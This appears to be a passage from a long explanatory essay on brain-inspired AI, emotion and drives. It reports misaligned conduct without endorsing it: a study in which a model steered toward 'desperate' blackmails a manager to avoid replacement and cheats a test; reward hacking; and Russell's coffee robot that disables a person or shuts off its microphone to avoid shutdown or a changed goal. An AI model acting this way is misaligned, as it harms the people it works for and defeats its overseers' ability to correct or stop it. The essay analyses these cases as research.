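The Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* covers some of these gaps. When Monty learned ten dissimilar objects without labels, it recognised them 89 per cent of the time after the first round. With ten similar objects the figure was 79 per cent, but Monty had combined an average of 2.8 objects in each model, and the scoring accepted any object in the model as correct. In another test, the researchers swapped one object for another without telling Monty. Monty identified the new object 12 per cent of the time with a camera-like sensor and 6 per cent with a finger-like one. Guessing among the ten objects would be right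 10 per cent of the time.

Monty was less accurate on real images than on simulated ones. The team scanned 12 real objects, trained Monty on the scans and tested it on pictures from an iPad's depth camera. It identified the object in 73 per cent of pictures taken under normal conditions, compared with 80 per cent in a similar simulated test. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent in dim light, 40 per cent when a hand partly covered the object, and 44 per cent in bright light or with another object alongside.

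### Progress in 2026 and the distance to language

The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) progress review reports that the team added burst sampling, which generates new hypotheses when the evidence for even the best existing one stops growing. This addresses the swapped-object problem. The team also finished a research prototype of a two-dimensional sensor module and improved Monty's handling of objects made of parts.

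An outside researcher has reproduced much of the basic result. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, moved Monty's benchmarks to a different simulator. On all 77 objects in familiar orientations, Monty was right in 220 of 231 trials (95 per cent), below the 98.3 per cent the project reports. With new orientations and noise, it was right about 87 per cent of the time.

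It is still largely unable to handle objects that change. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* gives the example of a stapler, which opens, closes and ejects staples. The project proposes that a system learn such changes separately from the objects, so that it could recognise a familiar movement in something it has never seen before. In November 2026, Goria knew of no implementation.

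Language is further away. Leadholm and colleagues describe people as first learning about objects, which they explore by moving their eyes and fingers, and only later building language and other abstract knowledge on top. Monty is still at the first stage and does not yet learn language, think abstractly or plan. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) question session, people asked how soon it would learn language and how the team would extend it to abstract thought and planning.

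Mainstream AI has developed in the opposite order, with language models first and robots later. Monty's success with mugs and spoons supports the idea that reference frames help with perceiving objects. It is very weak evidence that they also underlie mathematics or conversation, since nobody has built a version of Monty that attempts either.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, made a more direct attempt at brain-inspired reasoning. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes a network with 27 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Its two modules run at different speeds, an arrangement its designers compared with the brain's hierarchy and its slow and fast rhythms. The fast module takes several steps while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, and the fast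 one continues from the new state. An outer loop repeats this procedure up to 16 times so the network can refine its answer.

The team tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model scored 40.3 per cent, against 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model. It also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples.

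Wang and colleagues also reported a resemblance to the brain. Activity in the slow module varied in about three times as many independent ways as activity in the fast one, and they found a similar ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. But this resemblance can't show that the two-speed design made the model good at puzzles. To test that, researchers have to run an ablation, in which they replace the design with an ordinary one, keep the model's size and training the same, and measure its performance again.

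The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). On private puzzles, the model scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original, even though nobody had tuned its settings.

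The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the model refine its answer once raised its score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight roughly doubled it. The model had also trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the answers. When the foundation trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full training set, so most of its ability was specific to the puzzles in the test.

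Wang and colleagues said that brain rhythms had also inspired the way they trained the outer loop, so neuroscience may have led them to the part that worked. But engineers had already used repeated refinement, and the two-speed hierarchy that gave the model its name contributed little.

*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which kept the refinement but replaced the two modules with a single small network. The paper also dropped the biological arguments. The model has at most 7 million weights, yet it scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and 87 per cent on the hard Sudoku puzzles.

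She then put some of the original features back, one at a time. With two separate networks, the Sudoku score fell from 87 to 82 per cent. With the original training shortcut, which calculates errors only for the last step of each pass, it fell from 87 to 57 per cent. Wang and colleagues had defended this shortcut partly as more biologically plausible than standard backpropagation through every step, but in this case the brain-like restriction seems to have lowered the score considerably.

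These results apply to small networks and a few kinds of puzzle. A two-speed hierarchy might be more useful in a larger system or on longer tasks, but showing this would require the same kind of test there.

### A language model with spikes

SpikingBrain is a language model that copies the brain at the level of physical parts. Yuqi Pan and colleagues, in a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduced it in 2025. It can turn each number that a unit passes on into a count of spikes. If the threshold for a spike is 0.5, a value of 1.6 becomes three spikes. A value close to zero produces none, so a chip designed for spikes would have nothing to calculate.

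The smaller version has 7 billion weights and recovers almost 90 per cent of the performance of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, on standard tests. Pan and colleagues started with Qwen's weights, changed the architecture and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. Most of its command of language therefore probably came from Qwen, so the comparison shows how much ability survived the conversion rather than what a spiking network can learn from scratch.

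SpikingBrain's one large advantage is its speed on long inputs. Given 4 million tokens, it starts its answer more than 100 times sooner than the original model. This speed comes from a change to the attention step. Standard attention compares every token with all the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. SpikingBrain uses forms of attention for which the work only doubles. Many language models with no connection to neuroscience use similar methods.

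The spikes are meant to save energy. About 69 per cent of the possible spikes did not occur, and the team estimated that the arithmetic would use 97.7 per cent less energy than standard 16-bit calculations. A fairer comparison is with 8-bit calculations, which are commonly used to make models more efficient, and there the estimated saving was 85.2 per cent. These figures are estimates for a suitable chip, but the team ran the model on graphics processors. Confirming the benefit would require running the spiking and 8-bit versions on the best hardware for each and measuring the electricity they use.

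### Which parts of Monty do the work?

Researchers have removed some of Monty's parts too. In tests by Leadholm and colleagues, a finger-like sensor that followed edges and curves finished sooner and identified more objects than a camera that moved at random. Letting Monty choose informative places to touch raised accuracy only from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and reduced the median number of steps only from 30 to 28. Voting among more modules greatly reduced the number of steps but left accuracy about the same.

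Goria's study shows how easily such a test can mislead. He simulated four boxes that looked identical but had a hidden weight in different places. Monty identified the right box 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Goria then added the laws of motion to its learning module, so that it could also use a box's movement when thrown to identify it. After three throws, this version identified 79 per cent of the boxes. For comparison, he put the same laws in a separate program, which read Monty's hypotheses once and then ranked them by how well they explained the throws. This program identified 68 per cent.

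Using the motion while Monty was still gathering evidence helped, but it made little difference whether the physics was built into the column or kept in a separate program. Goria's first comparison seemed to favour building it in. When the separate program read Monty's hypotheses again after every throw, however, it identified 84 per cent, a difference from the built-in version that could easily be due to chance. On seven sets of look-alike household objects, the built-in version scored 78 per cent and the improved separate program 77.

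Nobody has run the equivalent test on Monty's central idea. The Thousand Brains Project acknowledges "clear similarities" between its learning module and particle filters, which roboticists have long used to work out where a robot is. The program starts with many guesses about the robot's location in a building. Each time the robot moves, the program shifts every guess by the same movement and discards those that don't fit what the robot senses. Monty does much the same with locations on a mug. In a 2014 study, Björn Browatzki and colleagues had already used a particle filter to help a humanoid robot recognise objects in its hand.

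Hawkins's group may therefore have used neuroscience to arrive at a method that engineers had already found another way. Comparing Monty with a particle filter that had the same depth data, but no modules modelled on columns, would be more informative than comparing it with a vision transformer. If the particle filter performed equally well, Monty's performance would be due mostly to explicit three-dimensional coordinates and the careful use of movement. The Thousand Brains theory would still go beyond ordinary particle filtering in claiming that the same module can learn language and mathematics. Testing that claim will require a version of Monty that can attempt to learn them.

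## Does human-level intelligence need instinct and emotion?

Monty can choose where to move its sensor next, but it never gets hungry, frightened or lonely, and language models don't seem to either. People often draw three conclusions from this, each of which needs its own evidence: that machines that only learn have no instincts, that without instincts they have no emotions, and that without emotions they will never be fully intelligent.

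Whether a learning system has innate drives depends on its design. A robot has something very like an innate drive if a programmer builds in a reward for recharging its battery before it has learned anything. Whether a system has emotions depends partly on whether the word means a state that changes behaviour in characteristic ways or a feeling. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without wanting to win, and even a system with neither drives nor emotions could be fully intelligent, unless some intellectual work can be done only with one or the other.

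### What instinct and emotion do in the brain

In *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Byrnes compares instincts to what programmers call business logic, the parts of a program that handle specific practical requirements. For example, a tax program might attach an extra form whenever a company is in California or Texas. No general principle yields that rule, so a programmer has to write it in. Similarly, the genome has to specify which muscles contract when an animal vomits. It also has to make a mouse run when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, because the blob is probably a bird, and a mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably die before it did.

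Other instincts are drives, which change what an animal wants. When an animal is undernourished, its brain produces hunger, makes food more rewarding, reduces fertility and dulls pain.

Emotion is harder to define. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) treats emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will try to escape or avoid. For example, praise makes a person happy. When expected praise never comes, they may feel angry if they can do something about it or sad if they can't. They feel fear when a bus speeds towards them and relief when it misses. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 unlearned rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes, gentle touch and pain, each specified by different genes. Other things become rewarding or punishing through association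 with these.

In Rolls's theory, the main function of emotion is to help animals learn to pursue goals. A child first learns that the chime of an ice-cream van predicts ice cream, so the chime becomes exciting. The child then learns which actions lead to ice cream, such as running outside or asking a parent for money. Excitement can motivate any action that works, unlike a reflex, which would connect the chime to one fixed response.

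Experimenters can distinguish this kind of goal-directed behaviour from habit by training an animal to work for a food and then letting it eat its fill of that food elsewhere. An animal with little training then stops working for the food, but one with long training carries on because the action has become a habit. Rolls argues that emotion plays much less part in habits. If so, emotion matters most while an animal is still working out what to do, which is also when it most needs intelligence.

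### Damasio's patients

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make good decisions comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One of them, whom he called Elliot, still did well on tests of intelligence and memory after surgery for a brain tumour, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages, and described all this with little sign of distress. The review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* calls the general pattern short-sightedness about the future.

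Damasio's group designed the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce the problem in a laboratory. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing what the decks contain. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs:

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
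| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. Healthy players, but not the patients, also began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain associates it with a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach. When the person later considers a similar choice, the reaction, or a trace of it in the brain, returns and steers them away from it. According to *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, the hypothesis implies that decisions become more random and less advantageous without these markers.

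Critics have focused on the card game. Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued in 2004 that healthy players do not need hunches, because they consciously know which decks are better. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains that Maia and McClelland considered the original questions too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck and estimate its average result, and found that players who chose well could usually explain why.

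The order of the cards suggests another explanation. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first loss, so players first learn to like it and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the decks so that the losses came early, and patients with damage in this area then played about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay, rather than trouble sensing danger.

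*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that it is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices, and that healthy players use quite different strategies. It also reports that defenders of the hypothesis consider none of these objections fatal, because other kinds of evidence support it. They also reply that the critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning.

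According to Rolls's theory, the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the damaged area, computes how rewarding things are. Damage there would impair a person's sense of what an option is worth, which suggests an explanation that does not involve the body.

On any of these accounts, the patients had real trouble outside the laboratory, which is good evidence that someone can pass intelligence tests and still lack something they need to manage everyday life. But what they lack could be a bodily signal, an estimate of value or the ability to revise that estimate, and a machine could have the last two without feeling anything.

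### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a patient of this kind in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*. As he remembered it, the man felt no emotion, took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what emotion corresponds to in machine learning, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

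The comparison makes sense given how companies train language models to solve problems. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model takes thousands of steps, produces an answer and receives a grade, which is the training signal for every step, so it learns nothing until it has finished. With a value function, as in temporal-difference learning, it can learn along the way. If the value function indicates after 1,000 steps that an approach to a proof is hopeless, training can immediately make the model less likely to choose that approach again.

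Unlike an ordinary value function, emotions are partly innate. Sutskever suggested that they modulate the human value function in a way that evolution hard-coded. He thought their simplicity might explain why they still work in a world so unlike the one they evolved in, though hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful.

This comparison is better evidence that emotion is useful than that it is necessary. Sutskever told Patel that anything one can do with a value function can also be done without one, "just more slowly". Learning a thousand times more slowly could still be a serious handicap. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary, instead takes the patient as evidence that evolution's designs can be very robust, since much else about him remained fine after he lost his emotions.

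A value function also leaves out much of what emotions do, because it gives only one number for how good or bad a situation is. A situation that causes fear and one that causes grief might get the same number, but they require very different behaviour. A fuller account has to explain how the brain produces many kinds of reaction and connects each to the right situations.

### Learning and steering

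Byrnes bases such an account on dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume, and at first its outputs may cause no more than twitching. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends it the rewards and other signals that train it. Byrnes uses this division to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with similar learning algorithms. As a simplified example, the human brainstem might send a reward for gaining social status, while the squirrel brainstem might send one for burying nuts.

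The steering subsystem needs its own senses because the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in the visual cortex will represent birds, so it cannot connect them to the circuit for running away. Which neurons do so depends on what the animal sees during its life. The genome can instead build a crude detector for expanding dark blobs in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, and connect that to the circuit.

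This solution does not work for abstract ideas. For example, Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who wrote the Asterisk essay on training signals, said in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* that he would be ashamed if the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. The brainstem can't have evolved to respond to podcasts or famous computer scientists, yet some innate reaction has to become connected to whichever neurons represent them.

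### How a Thought Assessor would work

Byrnes proposes that the connection comes from circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem. One of his best-developed examples, which Asterisk describes, is laughter:

1. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but no other sign of serious trouble. Many biologists think laughter evolved to signal that a fight is only play.
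2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and predicts whether the laughter circuit is about to fire.
3. What the laughter circuit then does shows whether the prediction was right. Inputs that helped keep their influence, and inputs that did not help lose it.
4. The assessor's output goes to the steering subsystem, so a learned idea can now set off an innate reaction.

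A simple learning rule is enough to show how irrelevant inputs lose their influence. Suppose an assessor has two inputs, one for a father's playful voice and one for a lamp. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The father tickles his baby while the lamp is on, and the baby laughs. The assessor predicted 0 and the right answer was 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. Later the lamp is on, but the father is away and the baby does not laugh. The assessor predicts 0.5, the right answer is 0, and the lamp's weight falls:

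0.5 + (0.5 × −0.5 × 1) = 0.25

If these two situations keep alternating, the weight for the voice approaches 1 and the weight for the lamp approaches 0, so the voice alone is enough to predict laughter. As the child comes to understand more, more things can activate the same neurons, and eventually a joke may do so without any physical danger.

Patel objected that nobody trains the brain on every case, and asked why a child who might flinch at an insect running towards them would also react to the words "there's a spider on your back". Marblestone answered that the assessor and the innate detector have different inputs. The detector responds only to something small, dark and fast. The assessor can use the brain's learned concept of a spider, which both the word and the sight of one activate.

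Shame could work the same way. An assessor would learn which situations come before the innate reaction, and "an expert thinks I am wrong" would eventually be one of them. But nobody knows what triggers shame before any learning. Marblestone suggests the steering subsystem has some crude built-in cues for status and friendliness.

Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or even thousands of Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum and related structures. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much like Sutskever's value function. Others predict goosebumps, tears or running away, so they could distinguish between equally unpleasant emotions.

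### Evidence for the theory

If the steering subsystem contains many separate instincts and the learning subsystem repeats a few general circuits, the steering subsystem should have more types of neurons. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that it does. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by their active genes, show that the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a far greater variety.

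Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

number of cell types = constant × (number of neurons)^b

They find that b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If b were 0.3 in one region and 1.2 in another, a tenfold increase in neurons would go with about twice as many cell types in the first region and about 16 times as many in the second.

The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory well, but they do not show that the extra types supply rewards. Many of these types may serve reflexes such as swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. The atlases also found great diversity in the thalamus, parts of which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent support, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it and thank him for help with the writing.

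Stimulating these regions provides more direct evidence about drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or behaviour like that of an isolated animal. In human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. The human results support the idea that even social emotions have roots below the neocortex, though the current could also have affected connected areas.

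Songbirds show that a brain can compute rewards that depend on a learned memory and on the social situation. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. According to Asterisk, the firing of its dopamine neurons reflects whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song instead of correcting it. Byrnes proposes a circuit that learns to predict innate reactions, but a circuit that compares notes with a memory does not necessarily work that way.

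Fruit flies are evidence that a brain can have many training signals at once. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. This would suit a set of separate assessors. Smell signals travel to both the mushroom body and a second area, the lateral horn. Byrnes points out that this matches his view that each subsystem needs its own senses.

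The evidence for innate drives and multiple training signals is strong, but the evidence for Thought Assessors is indirect. Nobody has recorded a human assessor learning to predict shame, and Byrnes has not fully worked out the circuits or the algorithm. Marblestone called the theory "very speculative" and told Patel it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. He thinks testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects.

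### Are training signals the brain's advantage?

Marblestone still thinks the theory points to what AI lacks. He suspects that people learn so much from so little data because evolution gave them many specific training signals, which act on different brain areas at different stages of development. Machine learning tends to use mathematically simple signals, such as how well a model predicted the next word.

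A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and two colleagues shows how a few such crude signals could help a learner acquire a series of skills. The model starts with an innate ability to detect when one thing makes another move. It labels the likely source of the movement as a hand, and so learns to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so if the model can also detect faces, it can learn to judge where someone is looking. That skill would help an infant pay attention to the same things as its parents.

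Sutskever gave Patel a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concluded that people may simply have better machine learning. A defender of Marblestone could reply that a drive to watch and imitate skilled people helps with any subject, including mathematics. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

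Even if innate drives matter, a machine would not need all the human ones. Byrnes considers a drive for curiosity essential, at least early on. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates why. The player earns no points until they climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key. DeepMind's 2015 system scored zero because it rarely reached a reward it could learn from. In 2018 OpenAI added a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and its system beat the average human score. The extra reward was effectively an innate drive, so designers can build such drives into learning systems.

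Byrnes thinks a capable system could later do without built-in curiosity, because it would have learned that seeking information helps with almost any goal. He adds that a machine with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a built-in tendency to attend to people and language. Newborn babies seem to have a similar tendency to attend to faces and speech.

He puts compassion, guilt and the other social instincts in a different category because some sociopaths seem to lack several of them yet understand the world, themselves and language well. This evidence is informal, but one such person is enough to show that general intelligence does not require the full set of human emotions. Comparisons between species suggest something similar. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning structures, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent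 in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. Frogs have plenty of instincts, so their lower intelligence is probably due to a lack of learning capacity.

### Reward in language-model training

Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text, and training with rewards usually comes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the model to score well with that network. Companies also train models with rewards for solving problems whose answers a program can check.

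Chen and Macosko contrast this with the brain, where drives shape learning from the start. They also note that training a model with rewards from human feedback often lowers its scores on some tests, even as people rate its answers as safer and more useful.

Hunger also continues throughout an animal's life, whereas the program that scored a language model in training is normally no longer running when people use the finished model. A meal leaves a rat unwilling to work for more food, but solving a problem has no similar effect on the model. Training may still have left the model with lasting tendencies, and whether these amount to drives of its own is a separate question from whether it has instincts.

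The philosopher Alex Kiefer argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) that copying the brain's reward functions would supply only half of what motivation requires. Living things act from changes that arise within their own bodies, and their thinking is inseparable from the physical processes that keep them alive. A digital computer suppresses random physical changes so that its program runs exactly as written. On this view, software cannot really want anything, however it behaves.

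Kiefer takes reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, as a sign that the motivation is missing. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. But as Chen and Macosko point out, people do much the same when they satisfy an evolved taste for nutritious food with refined sugar, and nobody concludes that people lack motives. Kiefer may still be right about what it takes to want something, but the argument gives much less reason to expect a machine without such wants to fail at intellectual work.

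### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Nobody designed language models to have emotions, but they learn from text written by people who have them. Predicting what an angry customer will write next is easier for a model that represents anger. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

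The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, then averaged that activity for each emotion. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, along with patterns common in emotionally neutral dialogues. Each result is an emotion vector, a list of numbers that describes how the model's activity differs when that emotion is relevant.

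Here is an invented example with two units and three emotions. If the average activity is (5, 2) for happy stories, (1, 2) for sad ones and (3, 5) for fearful ones, the overall average is (3, 3). The "happy" vector is then (5 − 3, 2 − 3), or (2, −1).

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still claimed to feel great.

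To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity or subtracted them while it worked, a method called steering. In the invented example, adding half of the "happy" vector would change activity of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5). They tried this on two tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the manager in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It can pass the test by cheating, with a shortcut that works only for evenly spaced numbers. With the same modest amount of steering in each case, the results were:

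| Steering | Blackmailed the manager | Cheated on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. A little extra anger increased blackmail, but with a lot more the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Extra desperation could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

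Pleasant emotions caused problems too. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. The model normally disagreed politely and suggested a test, but with the "loving" vector strengthened, it called the paintings a "profound gift".

The vectors also influenced the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. In chess, which uses the same scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 per cent of the time. The model had similar preferences before the training that turned it into an assistant, except that it was less averse to harmful tasks. Most of its apparent likes and dislikes therefore seem to come from human writing rather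 than from reward.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions. If an emotion is a state that influences behaviour in characteristic ways, the patterns are a good reason to reject the claim that learning systems have no emotions. Their existence does not show that the model needs them. To test that, researchers would have to remove all of these representations and measure how well the model still reasons and plans.

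### Why this does not settle whether anything is felt

These functional emotions differ from human ones. The model has no heartbeat or hormones. The same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story, and these vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no such lasting state in the model. The model can use earlier text to activate the same emotion again, which may be enough to make its behaviour seem consistent.

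None of these differences proves that the model feels nothing. Theories of consciousness differ on whether feeling requires a body or a lasting state, and the researchers' methods may have missed a state that the model stores in another form.

The steering results do not prove the opposite either. They show that a representation of desperation makes the model act as a desperate person might. The model would act this way whether it felt desperate or was only working out what a desperate character would do. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that they can.

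Asking the model how it feels does not help much, because training changes its answers. The researchers asked how it felt about possibly being retired by Anthropic. Before its training as an assistant, the model replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down and would accept the decision. Afterwards, it said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The training might have changed what the model feels, or only what it says, and its answer would be the same in both cases.

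## Does a machine without evolved instincts have no drives of its own?

A machine that feels nothing could still have drives, meaning lasting tendencies to seek or avoid something across many situations. Several well-known researchers think a machine will have only the drives that people deliberately give it. If they are right, the makers of an artificial neocortex could easily leave out a desire for power.

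### Maps, horns and natural selection

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. A doctor or a bank robber can use a map to reach town, but the map has no goals of its own. He argues that the neocortex likewise learns how the world works but has no motives, because those come from the old brain. On this view, designers who copied only the neocortex would have to add motives deliberately.

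Zador and LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) similarly argues that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, which built the goals of surviving and reproducing into even the simplest nervous systems. Zador and LeCun also argue that intelligence doesn't create an urge to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. People tend to assume that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together because intelligence helped individuals gain social rank among our primate ancestors.

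Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, put the point in one line: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought that stories of robot takeovers project the psychology of an aggressive male primate onto intelligence in general. He also expected engineers to add safeguards as they went along, as they do with table saws, and to have plenty of time because AI was progressing so slowly. That last expectation has aged badly, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Put together, it runs as follows:

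1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and it does not supply them.
2. Natural selection supplied the goals of animals.
3. Designers supply the goals of machines.
4. A machine will therefore have no drive for survival or power unless its designers choose to add one.

Many of the people most worried about AI accept the first premise. It is part of why they worry, since a very capable machine could pursue a harmful goal as well as a good one. The step to the conclusion is the weak point because it assumes that pursuing one goal never gives a machine reason to pursue others, and that the machine ends up with exactly the goal its designers had in mind.

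### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell attacks the assumption that goals stay separate. Imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off, and let the coffee be worth 1. The robot's expected reward is:

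leave the person alone: 1 − *p*

disable the person: 1

If *p* is 0.01, leaving the person alone has an expected reward of 0.99, so a robot that maximises expected reward presses the button. It does this without hatred, fear or any built-in wish to survive. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues only because it helps with the coffee.

Money, computing power and extra copies of oneself help with many goals too. The idea that very different goals lead to the same few instrumental ones is called instrumental convergence, and people usually credit it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. One of these instrumental goals is to keep one's present goals. In Byrnes's version of the story, someone walks over to ask the robot for tea instead. The robot predicts that once it hears the request, it will no longer fetch the coffee. That would fail its present goal, so it turns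 off its microphone.

Russell's result assumes that pressing the button carries no penalty. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty, *c*, for disabling a person. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is greater than *p*. When *p* is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough, because pressing is worth 0.98 and leaving the person alone is worth 0.99. If the risk of being switched off rises to 0.05, leaving the person alone is worth only 0.95, so the robot presses the button.

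A huge penalty would prevent that, but only for this button. A robot that can jam its own off switch without touching anyone still has an expected reward of 1, the full amount. The designers would have to penalise that and every other way to avoid shutdown they can think of, and a more capable robot may find others.

### What LeCun and Russell agreed on

Russell used the coffee example in a public discussion of LeCun and Zador's article, which Pace, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, later reproduced. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, had made the same point about an AI told to earn as much as possible on the stock market. Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, and LeCun gave five replies:

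1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and anyone can turn it off.
2. Only very stupid designers would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without "safeguard terms".
3. Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms later, much as education and laws shape people's objectives.
4. However intelligent a machine is, people can attack it physically. A virus has no intelligence to speak of and can still kill a person.
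5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar resources.

Even if the robot has no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee, it still has one until then. That reply also works only for errands that end, not for "keep the office supplied with coffee" or for Olds's stock trader. Adding new terms to the objective later raises the same problem as the tea example, because a machine that pursues only its present objective has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. The last two replies are about who would win a fight with the machine, so they don't show that it would have no reason to start one.

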